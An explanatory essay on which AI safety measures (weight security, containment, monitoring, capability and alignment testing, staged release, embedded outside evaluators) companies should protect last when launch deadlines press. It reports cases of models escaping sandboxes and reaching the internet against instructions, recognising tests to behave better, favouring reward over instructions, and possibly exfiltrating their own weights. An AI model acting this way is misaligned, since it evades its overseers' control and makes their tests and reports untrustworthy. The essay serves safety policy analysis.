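# Which AI safety measures should be the last to go under deadline pressure

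## Safeguards, deadlines and what can be cut

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the size of harm from an AI model. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, use many safeguards at once, from tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon to security on the computers that store the model. They use many because each one can fail. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that in 2025 skilled attackers with ten attempts could get past a model's safeguards about half of the time. Engineers call combining imperfect safeguards defence in depth, and it is normal in companies' written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of twelve companies and reports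 that all twelve include protections at release and eleven include security for the model itself.

Safeguards take time, people and computing power. A company close to a launch may have less of these than its safety plan assumed, perhaps because training overran or a rival is about to release first, and then it shortens or drops a safeguard. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, warned that competition could start a "race to the bottom" on safety. We need to know what the safeguards are and when each one is used in a model's life before we can decide which a company should give up last.

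### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review between stages, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Other developers use finer divisions. Meta, for example, separates internal, limited and controlled deployment from closed and open release.

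Training starts with a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and adjusts them until the model predicts text well. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program and a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that work. Throughout training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can test or return to.

Two safeguards matter from the first day. Security protects the model from unauthorized access, and containment limits what the model itself can reach. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so Shah and colleagues want to limit how many employees can access them alone, and to route ordinary work through interfaces that engineers can harden. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document, describes three layers of containment at OpenAI: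 a sandbox that restricts what the model may touch, virtual machines that separate its work from the underlying hardware, and a network boundary that cuts the whole computer cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually attack these layers to find weaknesses.

OpenAI also monitors its models because its other safeguards have holes. Automatic systems review everything its most capable models produce during research, and they alert security staff and pause the work if a model reaches the internet. Staff can also order a stop, which takes effect within 35 seconds. 日本時事新聞 reported that on 20 September 2026 an agent (a model that acts by itself over many steps) exploited a faulty setting in the system that translates internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began looking three minutes later,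 and the work stopped two and a half hours later.

Later in training, developers teach the model to refuse some requests by showing it examples of what it should decline and rewarding the better of two answers. OpenAI does not yet trust this refusal training to prevent harm by itself, so it relies on containment at this stage. Capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, also begin during training. Early on, they are mostly benchmarks that take few resources to run and show whether the model is so much more capable than its predecessors that it deserves a closer look, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers.

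A company's staff often start using a model weeks or months before the public does. OpenAI regards this internal deployment as a large change in risk, because the model leaves its sandbox and can reach the internet, the company's chat channels and its source code. So the company first runs alignment evaluations, which test how a model tends to behave, such as whether it bypasses a security restriction to finish a job. OpenAI builds some of these by replaying records of past coding work. It also checks how well monitors can follow the model. A model that writes down its intention to cheat in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer, is easier to catch than one that does not. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a public report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes an alignment assessment done before internal deployment. The company had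 introduced a 24-hour review before broader internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

Tests of this kind miss some bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built to work alone for long periods, that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted results to a public website against its instructions. OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed such behaviour, which the company found through limited, monitored use by staff. It paused access until it had written new evaluations and built a monitor that reads whole sequences of actions instead of single ones.

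External release brings many more users, some of them hostile. The developer runs further evaluations, and red-teamers, people or models that attack the system on purpose, look for failures before others find them. A separate program filters requests and answers, blocking those that would help with weapons, for example. The developer can also stage the release, giving access first to a few research partners under strict monitoring, then to verified customers, and eventually to the public, and deciding at each step whether to continue. Monitoring continues after release. OpenAI's human and automated investigators can combine evidence from several accounts, which a filter that checks one request at a time cannot do.

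### Measures that inform and measures that protect

Capability evaluations, alignment evaluations, red-teaming and interpretability produce findings, which prevent harm only if someone with authority acts on them. Security, containment, refusal training, filters, monitoring and staged release protect more directly, by making it harder for a thief, a malicious user or the model itself to cause harm.

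For Shah and colleagues, capability evaluations establish whether a model needs protection, and red-teaming establishes whether its protection is enough. They give the red team extra help, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers can. The results feed into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument can rest on the model's inability to do something dangerous, but if the model is able to do it, the argument has to rest on how hard the red team found it to make the model do it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any further reinforcement learning run at the frontier, and said it was still working towards full safety cases.

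Capability evaluations vary in depth. The quickest kind compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe. A more demanding kind tests whether the model can supply a skill that experts regard as the main obstacle to an attack, such as laboratory technique. In the most realistic kind, novices attempt a harmless imitation of the whole task, some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much better those with the model do.

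Interpretability, the study of a model's internal activity instead of its outputs, fits less well into the division between measures that inform and measures that protect. Shah and colleagues treat it as an aid that strengthens other measures. It has produced probes, which are small classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of deception or harmful content. A probe that runs while the model works serves as a monitor, so it protects as well as informs. Staged release also does both, since each step limits the harm and provides evidence for the next.

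### What runs short

Time is the obvious shortage before a deadline, but specialist staff, computing power and colleagues' goodwill also run out, and one of these is often a poor substitute for another.

AI companies use the same chips to train models, serve customers, and run tests and monitors. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI had temporarily stopped new sign-ups for its $200 subscription to preserve capacity for existing subscribers. A company that turns away paying customers because it is short of chips will notice how many its tests use.

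More computing power speeds up automated benchmarks, because their questions are independent and can be run at the same time, but it doesn't help a panel of biologists read the model's answers any faster. If a test plan has four days of benchmarks followed by ten days of expert review, doubling the computing power cuts the benchmarks to two days and the whole plan from fourteen days to twelve, and even unlimited computing power couldn't cut the plan below ten days.

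According to the Frontier Model Forum, automated benchmark comparisons take days, while tests of a single bottleneck skill take from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early findings look worrying. Studies with human novices need so many resources that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model.

Experts also have to be available when the model is ready. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI began recruiting outsiders to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch in March 2023. A company that starts looking for virologists in the week of a launch is therefore too late, however much it offers to pay them. Where a model can do the specialist's work, as when OpenAI uses its models to attack its own sandboxes, the company is short of chips instead of staff.

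Goodwill, the patience of colleagues whose work a safeguard slows, is harder to measure. OpenAI's monitor for long-running models can pause a session, and the employee must then review what happened and decide whether to let the model continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. Every false alarm wears down patience, and staff who run out of it may ask to be exempted from the monitor or look for a way around it. Extra computing power helps preserve goodwill only to the extent that it makes the monitor more accurate.

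### Four properties for comparing safeguards

A lock and a test have little in common, and choosing between them takes some shared terms of comparison.

One consideration is whether anyone could undo the harm that the safeguard prevents. The standard example of irreversible harm is harm from published model weights. No one can contain the weights after publication, and others can alter the model to get round its built-in safeguards, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*. Stolen weights pose the same problem. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can change it or switch it off. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that this helps mainly with risks that build up gradually, and much less with severe harm that comes without warning.

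Lead time is how long a safeguard takes to put in place. A filter is fairly easy to set up if an engineer instructs an existing language model to judge each request, but every check then uses computing power and delays the answer. A filter trained for the purpose takes longer to build but usually needs less computing power to run, as the Frontier Model Forum explains in a companion report on protective measures. A team that is short of time therefore tends to choose the first kind and accept the extra computing. Lead time also settles some choices in advance, because a company cannot decide in the last week to keep a safeguard that it never started building.

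Safeguards also depend on one another. If a company skips the capability evaluation, it does not know whether its model needs strict filters against biological misuse or hardly any, and a later safety case will lack that result. To reduce the wait for results, some developers spend more on protection, installing safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and finishing the tests while a limited group already uses the model.

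Safeguards can use computing power and delay work, as well as cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring in August 2026 added about 20% in computing overhead. A rule that two people must approve any access to the weights uses almost no computing power, but it may frustrate many researchers.

### Five answers

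The properties pull in different directions, and people who weigh them differently arrive at different views of what should go last. There are five main answers:

- Security should go last, because nobody can take back stolen weights.
- Tests should go last, because without them a company does not know what it is protecting against or whether its protections work.
- Staged release, monitoring and the ability to withdraw a model should go last, because no test before release finds everything.
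- No type of safeguard deserves a fixed place, and a company should keep whatever prevents the most harm for the time, staff and computing power it uses.
- The company should cut nothing essential and move the date.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions. Does shorter testing miss dangers that longer testing would have found? Does the danger start before release, while only the developer has the model? Can interpretability work wait until after the deadline? And do companies keep their published commitments and obey the law when they are under pressure not to?

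## The case for protecting security to the last

A developer can repair a weak filter or withdraw a model it regrets releasing, but it can't recall stolen weights or even find out how many people now have a copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that at least one model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly while among the most capable of their time. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

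A stolen model is also cheap to use. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

Most other safeguards do not survive the theft of a model's weights. Filters and monitors run on the developer's computers, so they do not protect a stolen copy. Refusal training is built into the weights, but a thief can remove it with further training, as Painter (2025) pointed out in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. Anthropic conceded in its May 2025 policy that a model might be unable to pass the company's red-teaming standard once outsiders have the weights, because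 a little further training would probably remove its safeguards.

Anthropic offers one of its 2026 models, Claude Mythos 5, by invitation only because it is so good at hacking, while another, Claude Fable 5, is on general release. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, the two have identical weights and Fable 5 differs only in having broader filters around it. Anyone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5's hacking ability.

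A company could test a model for months, build good filters and release it in stages, and a single theft would give the same model to someone whom none of these measures restrain. The filters would still limit misuse by the company's own customers, and the company would at least know from its tests what the thief can now do. But it would permanently lose its protection against misuse by anyone with a copy.

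Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, took this argument furthest in *What's the short timeline plan?*, published in January 2025. He imagined a company that expected to build AI able to replace its top researchers by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. He expected catastrophe by default unless the company met two minimum conditions: the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not successfully scheming against its developers, and the model's weights are secure. The weights matter because nobody can guarantee that whoever steals them will apply any of the work done to make the model safe. Hobbhahn counted the model itself as a possible thief, since it might copy its own weights out.

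But he thought it was probably impossible for the company to do everything RAND recommends for its highest security level with two or three years left, so "triaging seems necessary" within security too.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker a system at that level could be expected to stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

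| Level | Attackers it aims to stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, logs of access, a reputable cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, interfaces that make copying hard, two independent layers of security |
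| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data even while a chip is processing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the strategic next step, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

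The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of good ordinary practice applied everywhere. They disagreed more about each higher level. Their opinions on the top attackers ranged from thinking SL3 measures would be enough to thinking no system could seriously hinder them.

RAND judged SL5 impossible at the time and expected that achieving it would take help from national security agencies. It warned that some of the work might take years, but did not estimate how many years each level would take. In a later essay for the Institute for Progress, members of the RAND team wrote that the United States was still years from being able to protect AI systems against hostile states. They proposed a two-to-three-year government programme to develop the tools, and put the cost of full-scale SL5 data centres at tens of billions of dollars. Progress since then has been slow, and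 the first revision of a detailed standard for this level, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, dates only from May 2026.

Lisa Thiergart said in a talk called *Security* that the security level each company has reached is not public, and that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, which would fall short even of SL2. According to the IFP essay, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

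The companies' statements from 2026 leave the question open. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its current protections and to funding "moonshot" research on stopping the best-resourced attackers. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security at roughly SL4 for models that could automate AI research or stand in for the world's few leading weapons specialists, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing so alone. OpenAI announced in August that it required its strictest security for all work on Astra, a model it thought might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Outsiders can conclude that Astra is better protected than OpenAI's other models, but they cannot tell which of the attackers RAND describes would fail to steal it.

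### Why strong security has to start early

A team in its last week before a launch can still improve security by shortening the list of people with access to the weights, deleting spare copies and requiring a second person to approve access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible.

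Limiting outgoing data is another fairly quick step. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic took it when it launched Claude Opus 4. The limit works because the weights are so large. A two-terabyte file would leave in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would take 23 days at one megabyte a second, and somebody might notice in that time. The experts also disagreed about this measure. Some called it very useful and nearly free, while others called it ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. A skilled enough attacker can change a limit set in software, so RAND wants hardware to enforce it at SL4.

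OpenAI's experience with Astra shows the limits of quick security measures. Once it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level, OpenAI began to introduce isolated testing environments, tighter limits on network access, and stronger encryption and protection of the weights. But a significant number of its workloads had to stay paused until engineers moved them to the new environments. OpenAI put safety and alignment work at the front of the queue, so it evidently preferred to delay even that work rather than do it on less secure systems.

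Other measures cannot be sped up by spending more. SL4 may require a company to change how its data centres are set up, and SL5 needs specialized devices that nobody had developed when RAND wrote. Finding the right staff also takes time. Anthropic expected its own 2025 security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees, which would be 50 to 100 specialists at a company of a thousand. For SL4, RAND also wants a team with experience of intelligence agencies.

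RAND therefore qualifies its general advice to complete one security level before paying for the next. It says a company that must move up several levels within a few years should start the slow measures from the higher levels at once, alongside the easier ones. Hobbhahn expected companies to be tempted to delay, because the security they will need when they automate their research does not feel urgent yet. That security may take years to develop, so Hobbhahn thought it would exist only if someone showed a lot of foresight now.

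Anyone who wants to protect security to the last must therefore start work on it before other measures. In the final week, the decision is mostly whether to weaken existing protections, for example by giving fifty engineers direct access to the weights so they can fix a fault faster. In such cases, RAND's SL4 puts preventing leaks ahead of the organization's other goals and gives the security team the authority to enforce that priority.

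If the company must still choose among security measures, RAND's analysis suggests it would do better to give up on stopping the most capable states and stop all weaker attackers, rather than buy a few of the SL5 measures and remain vulnerable to criminals. Extra effort against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap against another, so a company that encrypts its weights and vets its staff can still lose the model through a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server.

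Unlike most safeguards, security doesn't have to wait for test results, which is a practical advantage when time is short. RAND suggests that a company could apply strong security measures by default to any potentially risky model it has not yet assessed.

### Anthropic's change of May 2025

Security standards can change close to a deadline. Anthropic's standard at the time, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, which is separate from RAND's SL3), required the company to be highly protected against most attempts to steal weights. It explicitly covered attackers including criminal groups, corporate spies and the company's own employees. It had originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees who secretly work for a foreign government.

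Version 2.2 of the policy, effective on 14 May 2025, widened the exclusion to "both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders". A footnote defines sophisticated insiders as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision in its public log of updates. On 22 May, eight days after the change took effect, the company announced that ASL-3 was in force for Claude Opus 4.

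Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. The first danger ASL-3 addresses is that a model might help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic thinks this risk depends on many people having an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets past the model's safeguards) than from theft. It also thinks the few employees capable of theft hardly change the risk. The second danger is a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher. Here Anthropic worried mainly that the model would sabotage work from inside, which requires no theft.

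Critics objected that the excluded group might include much of the technical staff, since Anthropic had not said how many people could request access. They also doubted that the company could keep out organized criminals under the new wording, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. On the second danger, they argued that a model able to do a junior researcher's work would be well worth stealing, since a less careful rival could use it to speed up its own research. They suspected from the timing that Anthropic had not been able to meet the old standard.

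The change log confirms the dates and the wording but doesn't show whether that suspicion is right. Anthropic may have met the old standard with temporary measures too costly to keep up. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* also describes the activation as a precaution, taken before the company was sure that Opus 4 needed this level of protection. And rewriting a requirement does not by itself weaken the security measures already in place. Still, the company made its security standard easier to meet about a week before first relying on it. The new version also requires less protection against insiders than RAND's SL3, which counts disgruntled employees among the attackers to stop.

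### Ordinary access, slower research and rival models

Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons leads to the general objection that most people who misuse a model don't need to steal it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes attackers who used ordinary access to its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models between December 2025 and August 2026 to operate faster and with fewer resources.

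Sometimes a developer itself gives people access to a model without some of its safeguards, and then even perfect security for the weights makes no difference. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had this access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even low-skilled attackers.

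Defenders of security can reply that the developer can still close a user's account or switch a filter on, but cannot cut off someone who has stolen the model. As the Frontier Model Forum pointed out, however, these controls do little against sudden, severe harm. If a user has already obtained the crucial instructions for a biological weapon, closing the account does not take them back.

Security also slows research. RAND says that SL4 requires companies to sacrifice considerably more productivity and convenience than the lower levels do, and its experts disagreed most about the measures that require the largest sacrifices. Small companies would suffer most. Painter, policy director at the evaluation organization METR, recounted a concern that a firm with 30 employees might have to stop all its research and put everyone to work on security. The IFP essay adds that the market will produce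 too little security, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and loses ground to competitors if it alone invests heavily.

Security would slow researchers less if they worked through hardened interfaces, which both RAND and Shah and colleagues recommend. The IFP essay suggests developing the tools for SL5 now and installing them only when a model is worth that much protection, which would not in itself slow anyone down. Neither idea helps a company that waits until the month of a launch, when it can restrict access only by keeping researchers from their work.

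A company that cannot stop the most capable intelligence agencies can still stop a criminal gang, which may be more likely to sell the weights or post them online. This matters because some doubt that the effort can succeed against a determined state, and Painter mentions a debate about how long a company could hold out. The threat from criminals is another reason to value a thorough SL3 above an unfinished SL5.

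The value of security also depends on which models are already public. RAND states that securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them. If a rival publishes an equally capable model, the effect is nearly the same, because a criminal can download that one instead. Painter said that since the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, companies had been asking what they should do if dangerous models are already widely available and their own caution no longer reduces the risk.

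A rival can also catch up without the weights by learning how the developer made them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that a brief conversation can pass some of it on. The rival would still need data and computing power to train its own model, so it would take longer to catch up than a thief with the finished weights.

That time can be valuable. Before releasing Mythos 5 more widely, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software, and kept the model from general release until the filters for Fable 5 were ready. If someone had stolen the weights in those months, attackers would have had the model before the defenders had finished their repairs, even if an equally capable model would have become public a year later. Security therefore matters most while a model is well ahead of anything people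 can download, and less as others catch up. A company can assume for a while that its new model is that far ahead, but it has to test the model to find out.

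## The case for protecting tests to the last

How much security a model needs depends on what a thief could do with it, which a company learns by testing. Decisions about other safeguards also depend on test results, so those who would cut tests last argue that a company without results has to guess how strong its other safeguards should be.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes this dependence explicit by linking a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability (biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. High ability of any kind requires strong security. High ability in biology and chemistry also requires protection against misuse before external release. High ability in hacking requires both of these, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal deployment.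 A team that skipped the tests would not know whether to spend its last two weeks on filters for public use, on supervising the model's internal use, or on neither.

A wrong guess about a model's abilities does harm in either direction. If the company underestimates its model, it releases something dangerous with too little protection. If it overestimates the model, its filters block legitimate questions from biologists, and its engineers spend scarce days on protections that nobody needed.

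The company also needs tests to find out whether its protections work. A filter may look finished and still fail as soon as someone rephrases a request. An employee who wants to postpone a launch also has a much stronger case if a test has failed.

But if a test shows the day before launch that the model needs a safeguard that takes months to build, the company can only postpone the launch or launch without the safeguard. Tests therefore have to start early, as security work does.

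### A survey of 76 experts

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey in which specialists compared 27 safeguards. The researchers collected measures from the literature, tried out 37 of them on 15 people at a workshop, and settled on the final 27. They then invited 303 experts on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination and weapons of mass destruction, and 76 completed the survey.

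The experts rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias. They also chose the ten measures they thought would work best together.

Between 62 and 87 per cent of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that third-party audits before release would be effective, and almost two-thirds put them in their top ten. Risk assessments before release, which include tests for dangerous capabilities, drew 70 to 86 per cent agreement. Only the reporting of safety incidents and security threats scored higher, at up to 91 per cent. Opinions on advanced information security were mixed, so the survey gives little support for making security the last measure to go.

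The survey is a weak guide to what a company should cut, however. Uuk and colleagues told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it, so the experts were not rating rushed tests. They did not have to weigh costs either, and choosing ten measures out of 27 is much easier than choosing which of two to keep this week. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, where people would know best how much time and staff each measure takes.

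The experts' comments may be more useful than their scores. Several warned that a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing that model, and that the value of an assessment depends heavily on who does it. If they are right, a company that saves time by dropping outside tests and keeping its internal ones loses much of the value of testing.

### What a short test can show

Suppose testers run a model n times and never see the failure they are looking for. If each run has a chance p of failure and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the p that makes this equal to 0.05. For large n, that p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

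After 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Cutting the test to 500 runs doubles that limit. Lowering the limit to one failure in a million uses would take about three million runs without a failure.

Short tests are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 20, testers who do 100 runs will miss the problem less than 1 per cent of the time. If it misbehaves in one run out of 10,000, testers who do 1,000 runs have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, and doubling the number of runs raises the chance to 18 per cent. The first hundred runs are far more useful than the last hundred, so a company that is short of time does better to shorten several tests than to drop one completely.

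These figures are optimistic, because real test runs are rarely independent. If 1,000 runs consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, and the model behaves much the same in every repeat, the testers effectively have only 20 independent runs, and the limit is roughly 15 per cent instead of 0.3 per cent.

The formula also covers only uses that resemble the test. Real users have long conversations and run into broken tools, and some look for failures on purpose. An attacker who finds one phrase that gets past a filter can reuse it, so a low average failure rate on ordinary requests is weak evidence of safety against attacks.

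Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better during the test. Running the test more times doesn't help, since a model that recognises it every time could pass every run. METR (2026) raised this problem in its review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR agreed that the risk was very low, though not negligible. But it thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that no company has before a launch.

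Capability evaluations have a different weakness, which is that they establish only a minimum for what a model can do, while the company needs to know the maximum. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement of ability as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

A quick test can fail to set an upper limit on what a model can do. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) tried to set one quickly by running the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR concluded that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find the limit. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks at the frontier of AI, based partly on the trend from earlier models and a small amount of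 information from Anthropic. That is a reasonable way to reach a judgement in a hurry, but it would fail for a model that departed from the trend, which is the kind testers most need to catch.

### Ways to shorten testing

Journalists have reported that companies gave their testers less time before some releases. Companies can save time in more careful ways, though each involves a trade-off.

A developer can run automated tests first and call in experts only if the results look worrying. OpenAI adopted this approach in 2025, partly because it was releasing models more often. Every model its framework covers goes through automated tests, each with a preset score that signals possible danger. An internal group of senior staff reviews the results and can ask for a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming by human experts or laboratory studies. If no test reaches its preset score, the group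 may decide that nothing more is needed.

This saves a lot of time, since most models never reach the slow stage. But an automated test measures only a stand-in for the real danger, such as answers to questions about laboratory problems instead of success in a laboratory. If OpenAI sets the warning level too high, a dangerous model never reaches the experts. The company therefore also plans periodic deep dives to check that the automated tests still measure what they should. These would be tempting to skip under deadline pressure, because no particular launch depends on them.

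Another way is to test an earlier checkpoint while training continues. The slow studies can then finish by the time the model does, and the company has longer to build any protections the results show are needed. But the model may change in the meantime. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour whatever the scoring procedure rewards over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning goes on, so a clean alignment result from the middle of training may not hold at the end. A sensible compromise is to do the slow studies on the earlier checkpoint and repeat the quick tests on the final one, treating the slow results as out of date if the quick ones have changed a lot.

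A company can also test only what has changed. OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, but ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a smaller or adjusted version of a model it has already found to be below the High threshold. It makes an exception if there is reason to believe the version is significantly more capable. Someone has to notice the increase, however, without running the full tests. Small increases also add up. Ten updates that each improve a model by 3 per cent make it about 34 per cent better, so the company should compare each update with the last fully tested model, not with the previous update.

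Better surrounding software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, as Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An unchanged model may therefore need new tests when its developer gives it new tools. OpenAI partly recognises this by requiring a reassessment when a significant new feature makes the earlier report out of date.

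### Standing access for outside assessors

Outside testers can lose days or weeks negotiating access and learning the company's tools before they begin. A company avoids most of this delay if it gives them standing access, so that they are already at work when a model is ready.

They may also see more. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), argued that testers who receive only the final checkpoint, shortly before release, come too late for some of the most severe risks, which may arise during internal deployment. Such testers also cannot check whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model, or how its staff respond to a warning. Apollo has an interest here because it does this kind of work, but a tester with only the finished model plainly can't answer such questions.

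Both Anthropic and OpenAI moved towards standing access in the autumn of 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access", and compared the arrangement with the bank examiners who work inside the largest banks. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, writes that Anthropic can remove some material from METR's publications, including customer data, legally privileged documents and details of model architecture.

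OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Two published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes further details of Apollo's agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

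| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with company laptops and office space | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams; staff may talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in preset categories; METR can say whether it thinks them justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; substantive talks with employees who lack prior approval must involve OpenAI | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
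| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, without pay | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, with their raw chains of thought | OpenAI can request redactions; Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models |

METR will also work at OpenAI, where it plans to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

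Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the voluntary programme but thought it fell short of Altman's promise.

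Anthropic's terms are broader, and they improve on its earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR. The reviewers worked from the August report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

Even so, outsiders may not be able to check the assessors' conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the argument.

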